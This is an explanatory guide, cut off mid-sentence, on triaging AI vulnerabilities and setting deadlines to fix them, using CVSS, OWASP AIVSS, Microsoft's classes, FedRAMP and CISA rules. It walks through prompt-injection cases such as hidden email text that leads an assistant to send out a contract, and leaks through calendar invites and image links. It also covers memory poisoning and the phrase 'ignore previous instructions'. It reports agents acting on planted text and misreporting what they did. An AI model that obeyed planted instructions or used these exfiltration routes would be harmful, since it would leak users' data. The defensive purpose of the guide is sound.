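# Tiered remediation planning for AI vulnerabilities: immediate, short-term and long-term response windows

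## What an AI vulnerability is and what it means to fix one

An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI model, or in the system built around it, that lets someone cause a harmful or unauthorised result. For example, a support chatbot might disclose another customer's address, or a coding assistant might run a stranger's command. Organisations learn of these weaknesses from their own tests, outside researchers or successful attacks. They record each one as a finding, an entry that lists its evidence, severity, owner and deadline. In remediation planning, they then decide what to switch off today, what to repair over the coming weeks, and what has to wait for a new model or a different design.

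Security teams have fixed vulnerabilities in ordinary software for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work, but it fits some parts of an AI system better than others. Much of the system is ordinary software, which a programmer can patch. The model at its centre gets its behaviour from training on data, so there is often no line of code to correct. How quickly and completely a team can fix a weakness depends heavily on which part of the system it is in.

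### The parts of a deployed AI system

Most current AI systems rest on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, lists fourteen levels that a defender has to protect, from the user to the model, in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). Six layers are enough to follow most findings.

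**Model weights** are the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model produces for a given input. A weakness in the weights is something the model has learned. CoSAI gives the example of a backdoor, where someone has planted a secret trigger phrase that makes a model classify harmful content as safe. A more familiar example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce output its developer trained or configured it to refuse.

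**System prompt.** The application's builder writes standing instructions that accompany every conversation and set out the assistant's role, its tone and what it must not do. Builders sometimes rely on these instructions as if the model were certain to follow them. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) describes a customer who talked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Either the chatbot's instructions did not forbid such a deal or they failed to prevent it.

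Many applications search a store of files or web pages and paste the relevant passages into the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anyone who can edit a source can therefore add text to the model's input. Fortune (2025) reported that after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the browser's AI agent.

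Some assistants keep a memory of earlier sessions and reuse it, so a planted note can keep causing harm long after the attack. CoSAI's incident framework describes AgentPoison, a research attack that plants malicious records in an agent's memory or knowledge base, then uses a short trigger phrase to make the agent retrieve them. Its end-to-end success rate was at least 63% on three agents. Accuracy on ordinary queries fell by no more than 1%, so routine quality monitoring would probably have missed the attack.

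**Tools and permissions.** A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. The weakness is usually that a tool has more access than its task requires. For example, a support chatbot needs only one customer's record, but its database account can read all of them.

Ordinary software, such as web servers, login systems and open-source libraries, connects the other parts of an AI system. An attacker who exploits a known flaw in one of those libraries may not need to send the model any input.

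### The email assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads and summarises incoming mail, drafts replies and can send messages on an employee's behalf. A software vendor built the assistant and rents the underlying model from a model provider. An outsider sends an employee what looks like a routine delivery query. The message ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading it to find the latest supplier contract in the mailbox and send it to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant processes the message, treats the hidden text as an instruction and sends the contract, without the employee having clicked on anything.

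This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The company is invented, but OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a closely similar exploit in the Atlas agent, found by OpenAI's own automated attacker, a language model trained to hunt for such weaknesses. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation instead.

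The email assistant has two weaknesses that need very different repairs. The first, in the model's weights, is that the model does not reliably distinguish its user's wishes from a stranger's text. The second, in the application's permissions, is that the model can send mail while it is processing a stranger's text.

### Software bugs and learned weaknesses

SQL injection is one of the best-understood flaws in web software, and it has a clean fix. A website is vulnerable when it builds a database command by inserting a visitor's text directly into it, because an attacker can enter text that the database then executes as part of the command. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text. After changing the code, the developer can repeat the attack to confirm that it fails. Rewording the attack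 does not help, because the separation does not depend on the wording.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the resemblance between the two attacks is misleading. An LLM has no separate channels for instructions and data; it receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to favour some parts of that text or mark other parts as data, but the underlying technology has no such distinction. He describes the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix the classical kind, but he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete cure and that organisations should design around the remaining risk. OpenAI, despite its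 commercial reasons to be more hopeful, also expects that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, though it believes continuous testing and retraining can materially reduce the risk.

For a team that has to repair a finding, three differences matter most.

- **The behaviour is probabilistic.** As CoSAI notes in its guidance on forensics, a model will not in general produce the same output twice, even from the same input and system prompt. If an attack works one time in ten, a tester who repeats it five times has a 59% chance of seeing no success at all (0.9 to the fifth power). One clean replay, which would settle the matter for many software bugs, settles very little here.
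- **The weakness appears under many wordings.** A filter that blocks "ignore previous instructions" stops that phrase. David C warns against this kind of blocklist because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase.
- **The weakness may return after a model update.** The evidence for this is more indirect. OpenAI describes its training against newly found attacks as building resistance into a particular checkpoint, which is one saved version of the weights. A later version from a different training run would not necessarily have the same resistance, so it seems prudent to treat every model change as a reason to test old findings again.

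MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo from the non-profit that runs several US federal research centres, similarly concludes that after testers attack a system and its owners mitigate the problems found, the system is "safer" in the areas tested but not safe in general.

The contrast between AI vulnerabilities and ordinary software bugs can be overstated. By David C's account, SQL injection dates from the 1990s and attacks peaked around 2010, so having a clean fix did not end the problem quickly. Many AI findings are also ordinary software bugs. Developers can fix an over-privileged database account or an outdated library with the usual methods and confirm the repair with a test. Teams that label everything involving a model "an AI problem" risk waiting for the model provider to solve something their own developers could fix this week.

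### Containment, mitigation and remediation

People use "fix" to mean containment, mitigation or remediation. Containment stops or limits harm at once without removing the cause, as when the company turns off the assistant's ability to send mail. Mitigation lowers the likelihood or impact of a vulnerability that still exists, for instance through a filter that catches many hidden instructions or a rule that an employee must approve each outgoing message. An interim control is a mitigation meant to hold only until a lasting repair is ready. Remediation removes the vulnerability.

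FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, draws a clear line between mitigation and remediation, though its rules were written for cloud services rather than AI. Its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) says providers may not treat the two terms as synonyms. Even a fully mitigated vulnerability still exists, with negligible risk, until the provider has remediated it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and FedRAMP expects providers to remediate these by CISA's due date even if they are already fully mitigated.

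Applying these terms to AI takes some care. FedRAMP (2026) defines a remediated vulnerability as one that the provider has neutralised or eliminated and that is "no longer detected". A provider can detect a flawed library by checking its version number, but detecting a weakness that a model has learned means trying attacks, and testers may stop finding ones that work because they have run out of ideas, even if the weakness remains. FedRAMP also takes its definition of a vulnerability from US law, which concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information systems. A contract sent to a stranger fits that definition easily, but a jailbreak that yields instructions for making a weapon does not.

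AI guidance uses these terms less precisely. CoSAI's incident framework uses "eradication" for the stage that removes root causes, but the actions it lists for that stage include stricter input validation, a revised system prompt and output filtering. When the root cause is a learned weakness, most of these are mitigations under FedRAMP's definitions. If a team rewrites a system prompt to address such a weakness and marks the finding "eradicated", the record is wrong because the weakness is still in the model.

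Whether a team can ever remediate a finding also depends on how the team words it. If the finding is "an outsider can make the assistant send company mail", the builder could remediate it by removing the send tool from every session in which the assistant processes outside mail. David C endorses the more general rule that while an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the finding is "the model follows instructions in incoming mail", the same change only mitigates it, since a hidden sentence could still distort the summary that the employee reads. A named person then has to accept the residual risk on the record, normally with a date for review. Where neither remediation nor full mitigation is possible, FedRAMP asks providers to apply partial mitigation promptly and in repeated steps. This is a fallback for cloud services, but it is closer to the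 normal case for learned weaknesses.

### Who can change what

The company that discovers the leaked contract cannot make most of these changes itself. CoSAI's responsibility framework divides an AI system into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model) and aims to assign exactly one accountable party to each component. In its worked example, a prompt injection gets past a customer-facing chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolation between tenants, which limits how far the damage spreads. The application developer is accountable for input validation and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is accountable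 for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and having an incident procedure.

Who controls the text that reaches the model depends on how the organisation obtained the system. The table summarises CoSAI's assignments. In its first two columns, the "customer" builds its own application, so builder and customer are the same organisation.

| Component | Runs a model on rented infrastructure | Builds on a managed platform | Buys a finished application |
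| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the user types | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application builder |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application builder |
| Prompts that call tools | Customer | Agent platform provider | Application builder |
| Safety prompts built into the model | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

The email assistant belongs in the last column. Its customer can change settings, withdraw the assistant from sensitive mailboxes or stop using it. The vendor can rewrite the system prompt, narrow the tools and add checks. Retraining the model is the model provider's job. By contrast, an organisation that hosts an open model on rented servers can alter the weights itself, and CoSAI makes it accountable for how the model behaves.

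The scheme has gaps. One cell in the table reads "Shared", which seems to conflict with the principle of a single accountable party. An outsider's email fits no row neatly, because the user did not type it and the builder did not choose it. The row for retrieved documents seems closest, which would make the email the vendor's responsibility. CoSAI also leaves the consequences of failure to regulation, contracts and governance policy, so a customer whose contract sets no repair time may have little leverage when it reports a finding. The Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes a separate catalogue of safeguards called the AI Controls Matrix, assigns responsibility differently. It divides 247 control objectives among five roles and lists the provider of orchestrated services separately from the application provider, according to the summary of its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility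 Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026).

### The three response windows

A response window is the time allowed for a defined step of the repair. The immediate window runs from the first hours to about a week and is mainly for containment and the first interim controls. The short-term window extends to about two months, long enough for a builder to change prompts, permissions and tools. The long-term window covers anything longer, usually retraining a model or redesigning an application. All three start when the organisation confirms the finding, so work on a long-term repair can begin on the first day. These lengths are a working convention and do not come from an AI standard. CoSAI's incident workflow lists containment, eradication and recovery in order but sets no number of days for them. FedRAMP publishes day counts that vary with the severity of the vulnerability, but it wrote them for cloud services.

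## Rating the severity of a finding

Triage is the first examination of a reported failure. A team works out what happened, mainly to produce a severity rating, which is later used to set the deadline for a fix. A report that "the assistant leaked a contract" doesn't give the team enough information to settle most of the rating, because it omits how often the attack works, which tools the assistant had, and whose data it could reach.

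### From a report to a rating

The team starts by reproducing the failure. For the email assistant, this means putting the attacker's message in a test mailbox with a dummy contract, asking for the same summary, and logging every tool call. The log is better evidence than the assistant's reply, which can report that a message was sent when it wasn't. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, describes a version of this attack in which the agent deletes the attacker's email after replying to it, so the team should copy the original message before doing anything else.

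The record also needs the exact model version, because a provider can change the model behind a product name. It should include the sampling settings (which control how much the output varies between runs), the system prompt, the enabled tools, and whatever was in the assistant's memory or retrieved documents. An experiment in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) shows how much the model version can matter. It used AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, calendar and file storage, and hid malicious instructions in the data that the agent's tools returned. With no defence in place, GPT-4o mini achieved the attacker's goal in 48% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. This was one researcher's test of one family of attacks, so it doesn't show that those three models are safe.

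To measure the attack success rate, the team repeats the attack under fixed conditions and reports a count, such as "12 of 50 runs delivered the dummy contract to an outside address". This can be inexpensive, as Owiredu-Ashley's 410 scored runs cost less than $15 in model fees. A greater risk is defining success too narrowly. When a defence removed the agent's email-sending tool, the benchmark's attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%. But in one run the agent still leaked the information by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark checked only for an email, so it counted that run as a successful defence.

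The next task is to establish what the attacker gains. Owiredu-Ashley grades the worst action that the agent completes on a scale from L0 to L6:

| Level | Worst result |
| --- | --- |
| L0 | No harmful effect |
| L1 | A control blocked the harmful action |
| L2 | A reversible action affecting only the user |
| L3 | An irreversible action affecting only the user |
| L4 | An effect on another party, an external address or shared data |
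| L5 | New privileges, such as standing access to a file |
| L6 | A chain of harmful actions that escalates |

The leaked contract is an L4. If the assistant also deleted the attacker's email, the result would probably be an L6, since the scale's example of an escalating chain is a leak followed by a deletion. Teams that use a language model to grade findings should check the chains by hand. Three model judges agreed with a rule-based grader on 86% to 97% of 188 sampled runs, but all three marked every L6 as an L4.

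The scale rates the kind of action regardless of the data involved, so leaking something as harmless as a lunch menu is also an L4. The team therefore finishes by identifying the affected users and data: how many employees have the assistant, which mailboxes it can open, and what those mailboxes contain.

Some of these facts may take days to collect. Analysts at the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assume the worst about any detail of a software flaw that the vendor has not disclosed, and they give a flaw published with no details the maximum score of 10.0. The same approach seems sensible for a provisional AI rating, which the team can lower as evidence comes in.

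### Microsoft's classification for AI systems

Microsoft publishes the severity classes its security team uses for reports about its own AI products. The four levels are Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. They are among the few public ratings written specifically for AI, and other organisations can use them.

Microsoft rates prompt injection by what the attacker achieves. An attack that exfiltrates another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, is Critical if it needs no user interaction and Important if it needs some, such as a click. The same two ratings apply to input perturbation, in which small changes to a valid input cause a wrong output. A separate entry covers attackers who can only influence the model's output. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the Microsoft post that introduced the scheme, states more explicitly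 that such a report is out of scope if only the attacker sees the manipulated response, and that the severity is higher if other users see the response or if it feeds into decisions about them.

The severity of an inference attack, in which someone uses a model's answers to work out hidden information, depends on how sensitive that information is. Microsoft takes its data classes from its older classification for online services. Customer and payment data are Highly Confidential, private source code is Confidential, internal business data with little sensitivity is General, and anything meant for publication is Public.

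| What the attacker infers | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive attribute of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A copy of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A property of the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
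| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |

These ratings apply only if the attacker can reach a "sufficient level of confidence or accuracy". Microsoft gives no figure for that level. The categories also overlap. A crafted prompt that gets a model to reveal another customer's confidential question is at most Important as input extraction, but it could be Critical as a prompt injection that exfiltrates data without a click. A team borrowing the scheme should decide in advance which category to use when two apply, and the higher rating is the safer default.

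Microsoft no longer counts system prompt extraction as a vulnerability. The introductory post had listed it as a vulnerability type and tied its severity to the sensitivity of the prompt. The current position makes sense if builders treat system prompts as text that users will eventually see. A builder who has put a database password in a system prompt still has a serious problem, but the finding to record is the exposed password.

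Microsoft does not assign severity ratings to reports of harmful content. It classes them only as in scope or out of scope for investigation, considering the depth of the response, how available the information already is, and the nature of the user's interaction with the model. Its categories, which it says may evolve, include hate speech, self-harm, and information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that is not readily available to the public. A jailbreak that produces dangerous weapons information and one that produces obscene language could both be classed as "in scope", so an organisation that sets its deadlines by severity would need its own scale for these cases.

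Ordinary security flaws in AI systems get the same severity ratings as they would in other software. For example, if someone steals a model's weights from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft treats the case as information disclosure, as it would for any other file.

### What CVSS measures

Most security teams already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports incident response teams, owns the system. CVSS was designed for software in general, not specifically for findings about AI models.

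An assessor chooses values for the eleven base metrics of CVSS 4.0, listed in a guide by the security company Sophos. Five describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, and whether it requires special conditions, privileges or user interaction. The other six rate harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for any systems beyond it. CVSS 4.0 then assigns the combination of values to one of 270 groups, looks up that group's score, and lowers it if the vulnerability is less severe than the worst in the group. Scores of 9.0 or above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

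The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The NVD publishes scores only for the base metrics, which describe the flaw but not whether anyone is exploiting it or how much a particular organisation depends on the system. Other metrics cover those questions, but according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, they default to the highest severity until someone changes them.

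CVSS works fairly well for an AI finding with a clear effect on data. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker extract a user's data, scored 9.3, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. CVSS works much less well for findings without a clear effect on data.

Harmful content is one problem, because a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions may not harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any system. An assessor who follows the definitions would then enter "None" six times and get a score of 0.0.

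CVSS also has no metric for an attack's success rate. The closest metrics are Attack Complexity, which the security company Sysdig describes as the steps needed to get past existing defences, and Attack Requirements, which covers conditions such as two processes happening to run in a particular order. An injection that works 5% of the time could receive the same values on both metrics as one that works 95% of the time.

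The impact metrics can also be too coarse. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) scored eight prompt-injection attacks with an earlier version of CVSS and got results from 5.9 to 9.3. All eight had the same values for integrity (high) and availability (none), and confidentiality varied only between none and low. Most of the spread therefore came from judgements about complexity, user interaction and whether the harm crossed into another system.

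The weight given to user interaction can be especially contentious. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis described SearchLeak, a chain of flaws that let an attacker steal emails and files through Copilot after the victim clicked once. Varonis called it critical. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), Microsoft scored it 6.5 (Medium) and cited the click as a mitigating factor. Under Microsoft's AI classes, a one-click theft of another user's data would be Important. A buyer who sees only one of these labels could easily misjudge the flaw, so every finding should name the scale behind its rating.

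*CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risk, argues that CVSS lacks AI-specific modifiers and cites work on its limits in systems that change over time. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a study of add-on "skills" for AI agents, argues that CVSS misses the extra danger when one skill can read private data and another can send it out. This objection seems only partly right, because CVSS 4.0 does record harm to systems beyond the vulnerable one, although the assessor has to know which tools the agent can combine.

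### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) builds on CVSS by adding points for what an AI agent can do. The current version, v0.8, is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). Version 1.0 does not appear to exist yet.

The assessor begins with a CVSS 4.0 base score and rates ten characteristics of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. These are its autonomy, tools, use of natural language for control, use of context, variability, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and ability to modify itself. Their total is the factor sum. The calculation has two steps:

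Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the attack is theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the factor sum is 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. With no mitigation, the final score is 7.1 (High). OWASP concludes that when most of a score comes from the uplift, the team should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before working on the underlying flaw. This is probably the most useful part of the system for remediation planning, because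 the factors help identify a repair.

The numbers deserve less trust. All ten of OWASP's worked examples are rated High or Critical, although four start from a CVSS score of Medium or Low. This is partly because OWASP chose serious risks and assumed no mitigation, but a scale that rates nearly everything as urgent gives little help with setting priorities.

The mitigation factor for strong safeguards is 0.67. It lowers even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, so no strongly mitigated finding can rank above Medium. OWASP requires evidence that the safeguards work reliably under real conditions. It describes 0.67 as a provisional value, reached by consensus, that it still has to calibrate against real deployments.

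The formula has already changed once. Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, used that version and turned a CVSS score of 8.9 into an AIVSS score of 6.3, which implies a factor sum of about 4. With the same inputs, version 0.8 would give 9.3, moving the finding from Medium to Critical even though the system had not changed.

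OWASP warns users not to average scores across findings or rank them by decimals within a band, because the scores are ordinal, meaning they order findings without measuring the distance between them. A similar objection applies to the AIVSS formula, which adds ten rough ratings as though each were worth the same. The formula also has no input for how often the attack worked in testing, although an agent with more variable behaviour gets a higher factor sum.

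### Success rate and severity

Multiplying severity by success rate works badly when attempts take little effort, because it treats a rare success as a minor problem. Suppose the hidden instruction in the delivery query works once in a hundred times. An attacker who sends it in a bulk email to 1,000 employees with the same assistant can expect about ten leaked documents. The measured rate also applies only to the wording that the team tested, and an attacker can look for a more effective one.

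A low success rate is more reassuring when each failure has consequences for the attacker. The attack might need a paid account that the provider suspends after a few attempts, or a failed attempt might leave a strange message that an employee is likely to report. Conversely, an attack that works nearly every time can be trivial, as when hidden text makes a summary rhyme.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Owiredu-Ashley tested spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from instructions. GPT-4o mini's attack success rate fell from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs reaching L5 or L6 rose from one to three. With roughly 50 runs each with and without the defence, that rise could easily be chance, but a team that recorded only the success rate would have had no reason to investigate it.

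The team should therefore record a finding's severity and success rate separately. The worst result the team has demonstrated sets the severity, while the success rate and the cost of an attempt help to rank findings of equal severity. Microsoft allows for this by considering ease of exploitation alongside its tables, but it sets no percentage at which a rating should change.

### Rating the email assistant

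With sending enabled, the email assistant gives an outsider a confidential contract and sends mail in the employee's name. Either result satisfies the impact test for Microsoft's top two classes, so the rating depends on whether the user had to interact. Critical seems the better rating, because summarising mail is the assistant's normal function and the employee never had to open the message or click on anything in it. A strict reader could still count the employee's request for a summary as interaction and rate the finding Important. If the assistant summarises new mail automatically, the finding is clearly Critical.

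With read-only access, the same hidden text can still distort the summary, for example by adding a false claim that a supplier has changed its bank details. The attacker has influenced the output but has not taken data or acted for the employee, so the finding fits neither the Critical nor the Important description. It is still worth recording because someone other than the attacker sees the false summary and may act on it.

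That lower rating holds only if the whole application is read-only. A calendar tool that can invite outside guests can also send data out, as Owiredu-Ashley's experiment showed. So can a display that automatically loads images from the web, because the model can put the stolen text in an image link's address, and the employee's browser will send that address to the attacker's server.

| Version of the assistant | What the attacker can do | Rating under Microsoft's classes |
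| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends mail without approval | Steal the contract during a routine summary | Critical |
| Sends mail only after the employee clicks to approve | Steal the contract if the employee approves | Important |
| Read-only, with no other way out for data | Distort the summary | Neither Critical nor Important |
| Read-only, but loads outside images automatically | Steal the contract through an image address | Critical |

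Microsoft's prompt-injection ratings do not vary with the class of data, so its table does not account for the value of a contract. A company using the ratings may want to add that distinction, so that an assistant with access to payroll or legal mail takes priority over one that reads only a shared newsletter inbox.

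## Turning a rating into a deadline

A severity rating ranks a finding but does not set a deadline. To set one, a plan has to specify when the countdown starts, what result meets the deadline, and which new facts would change it. Without those details, "fix within four days" could mean that the flaw is gone within four days of an outsider reporting it, or that someone has switched off a risky tool within four days of the team rating the flaw.

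Two sets of US federal rules from June 2026 give detailed methods for turning a rating into a deadline. CISA's directive covers the systems of civilian agencies, and FedRAMP's rules cover the cloud services those agencies buy. Both were written for ordinary software and cloud services, so some parts apply better than others to weaknesses in AI models.

### When the clock starts

Suppose an outside researcher tells the email assistant's vendor about the hidden-text attack on a Monday. The vendor reproduces it on Wednesday and finishes rating it on Friday. A deadline could run from the report, the confirmation or the completed rating. A four-day window would end on Friday if it ran from the report, but on the following Tuesday if it ran from the completed rating.

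Counting a deadline from the date of the report encourages the team to examine reports quickly, but it also creates a deadline for every mistaken report. The three response windows start at confirmation to avoid this. However, a team can then put off confirming a finding, and the delay can look reasonable when an attack works only some of the time.

FedRAMP starts the repair window once a vulnerability has been evaluated, and sets a separate deadline for the evaluation. It has four certification classes, A to D, and Class D has the shortest windows. According to FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), a Class C provider should evaluate every vulnerability within five days of detecting it, and a Class D provider within two. A Class C provider with a four-day repair window could therefore take nine days from detection to repair. For the most serious Class D findings, the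 repair window is 12 hours, so the evaluation could take four times as long as the repair. An organisation that adopts the repair windows should also adopt the evaluation limits, because slow triage could otherwise delay repairs longer than the deadline was meant to allow.

It makes sense to record the time of all three events, whichever one the deadline is counted from. FedRAMP requires providers to report when they detected a vulnerability and when they finished evaluating it, which lets a customer see how long each stage took.

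Plans also need to specify whether their deadlines include weekends. CISA's directive counts weekends, as IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) points out. In *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, Carpenter (2026) expects Friday disclosures of serious flaws to be very unpopular.

### What meets the deadline, and what moves it

CISA's directive requires agencies to remediate a vulnerability by its due date. A provider can meet a FedRAMP window by lowering the vulnerability's impact rating through partial mitigation, full mitigation or remediation. The email assistant's vendor may therefore meet a FedRAMP deadline by turning off automatic sending, without changing the model. FedRAMP's rule is more usable for learned weaknesses, because a team can often reduce the harm within days even when nobody can remove the cause.

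It is less clear how much a temporary measure counts under CISA's directive. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026), from a company that sells vulnerability-management software, argues that patching is not the only way to remediate. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, from the law firm Covington & Burling, explains that taking a system off the internet can change which deadline applies. On that account, disconnecting the system may give the agency more time, but the agency still has to repair it.

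Deadlines can also get shorter. When CISA adds a flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), the agency's deadline tightens immediately, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). For an AI application, comparable events would include:

- evidence that someone has used the attack
- a new tool or data source that raises the possible harm
- a model update after which the attack works more often
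- a failed retest of an earlier mitigation.

FedRAMP's rules do not specify what happens to the due date when a rating goes up. A cautious approach is to start the shorter window when the new fact emerges, but keep the original deadline if it comes first. Suppose a finding has a 16-day window, and on day 10 the vendor adds a tool that shortens the window to four days. The new deadline is day 14. If the vendor adds the tool on day 14 instead, the deadline stays at day 16, because the four-day window would end on day 18.

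Lowering a rating should require more evidence than raising one. The team should repeat the original attack and reworded versions of it against the changed system before extending the deadline.

### CISA's directive on security updates

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, is a binding operational directive, meaning that US civilian federal agencies have to follow it. It replaces BOD 19-02, from 2019, and BOD 22-01, from 2021, which Tenable says gave agencies 14 days for newer KEVs and six months for older ones. The directive bases each deadline on four questions:

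- **Public exposure:** Can untrusted people reach the affected asset over a public network such as the internet?
- **KEV status:** Has CISA listed the vulnerability as one that attackers have used?
- **Exploit automation:** Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- **Technical impact:** Does the attacker gain total control of the asset, or only partial control?

The CVSS score doesn't affect the deadline under the new scheme. Carpenter considers this the largest change, because security teams have usually tied their deadlines to that score. A flaw that attackers are already using now needs prompt attention, even if a higher-scoring one on an isolated machine can wait.

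The four questions give 16 combinations of answers. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists them all, and they reduce to six cases. In the table below, "total control" counts as a yes to the technical impact question.

| Factors present | Time to remediate |
| --- | --- |
| All four | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Any three | 3 days, with forensic triage if the three include both KEV status and total control |
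| Any two | 14 days, except that automation with total control gets 60 days |
| KEV status alone | 14 days |
| Public exposure alone, or automation alone | 60 days |
| Total control alone, or none | Next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild |

Forensic triage means examining the asset for signs that an attacker has already broken in. CISA's guidance sets out an hour-by-hour schedule for doing this.

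A KEV never gets more than 14 days, even on a machine that outsiders can't reach. Taking a system off the internet doesn't always extend the deadline. If all four factors are present, removing public exposure still leaves the agency with three days and a requirement to carry out the triage. Summaries of the directive can miss some cases. Tenable describes three days with triage as the rule for every KEV that gives total control, but CERT/CC lists 14 days where the asset is not exposed and the attacker cannot automate the exploit. Anyone programming these deadlines into a ticketing system should work from the full set of combinations.

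Much of the scheme's appeal is that it lets agencies postpone many fixes. Tenable reports that when CISA analysed one large civilian agency, only 1% of vulnerability instances fell into the three-day group, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Findings about AI applications would probably be distributed differently. A public chatbot is exposed by design, and sending it text is easy to automate. If an attack on it works reliably, two factors are present and the team has at most 14 days to respond, even if the attacker gains very little.

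### Findings without a CVE identifier

The directive is hardest to apply to AI because it relies mostly on data published for each CVE identifier, a public reference number for a particular vulnerability, usually in a particular product. CISA publishes the KEV status, exploit automation and technical impact for each CVE, so an agency has to determine only the public exposure itself. Even for ordinary software, agencies may encounter gaps, since Carpenter notes that the data on automation and impact have not traditionally covered every CVE.

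Some AI findings have a CVE identifier, including EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. But a jailbreak, or a weakness in how one company configured its assistant, often doesn't. A team whose finding has no identifier has no published answers to look up. Its answer on KEV status will always be no, even though thousands of people could be using the jailbreak, because CISA's list refers to vulnerabilities by their CVE identifiers.

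The team therefore has to answer all four questions itself. A reasonable substitute for KEV status is credible evidence that someone has used the attack outside a test, whether from the organisation's own logs, the model provider or a public report. For automation, FedRAMP has a helpful default, which requires providers to assume that an attacker can automate the exploit unless they have evidence otherwise.

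In the email assistant example, automation is present because an attacker can automate the sending of malicious mail. Stealing a contract gives the attacker limited access to information, which CERT/CC defines as partial impact. That definition also covers an exploit with a low random chance of gaining total control, so it suits attacks that only occasionally work. Public exposure is harder to decide, because outsiders can't log in to the assistant but their mail reaches it. The deadline is 14 days if the team counts the assistant as exposed and 60 days if it doesn't. Once there is evidence that attackers have exploited the flaw, an exposed assistant would have three factors and a three-day deadline.

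Sixty days seems far too long to fix a flaw that lets a stranger steal contracts by email. The exposure test works better for a server with a public address than for a program that reads whatever strangers send. FedRAMP has a better test for this case.

### FedRAMP's matrix

FedRAMP asks whether a vulnerability is internet-reachable, meaning that something sent from the internet could trigger it, even if the affected system isn't directly connected to the internet. Its example is SQL injection against a database on a private network, where an attacker's text arrives through the public website. A malicious email reaches the assistant in much the same way.

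The provider also decides whether the vulnerability is likely to be exploitable and estimates the harm to its government customers on a scale from N0 to N5:

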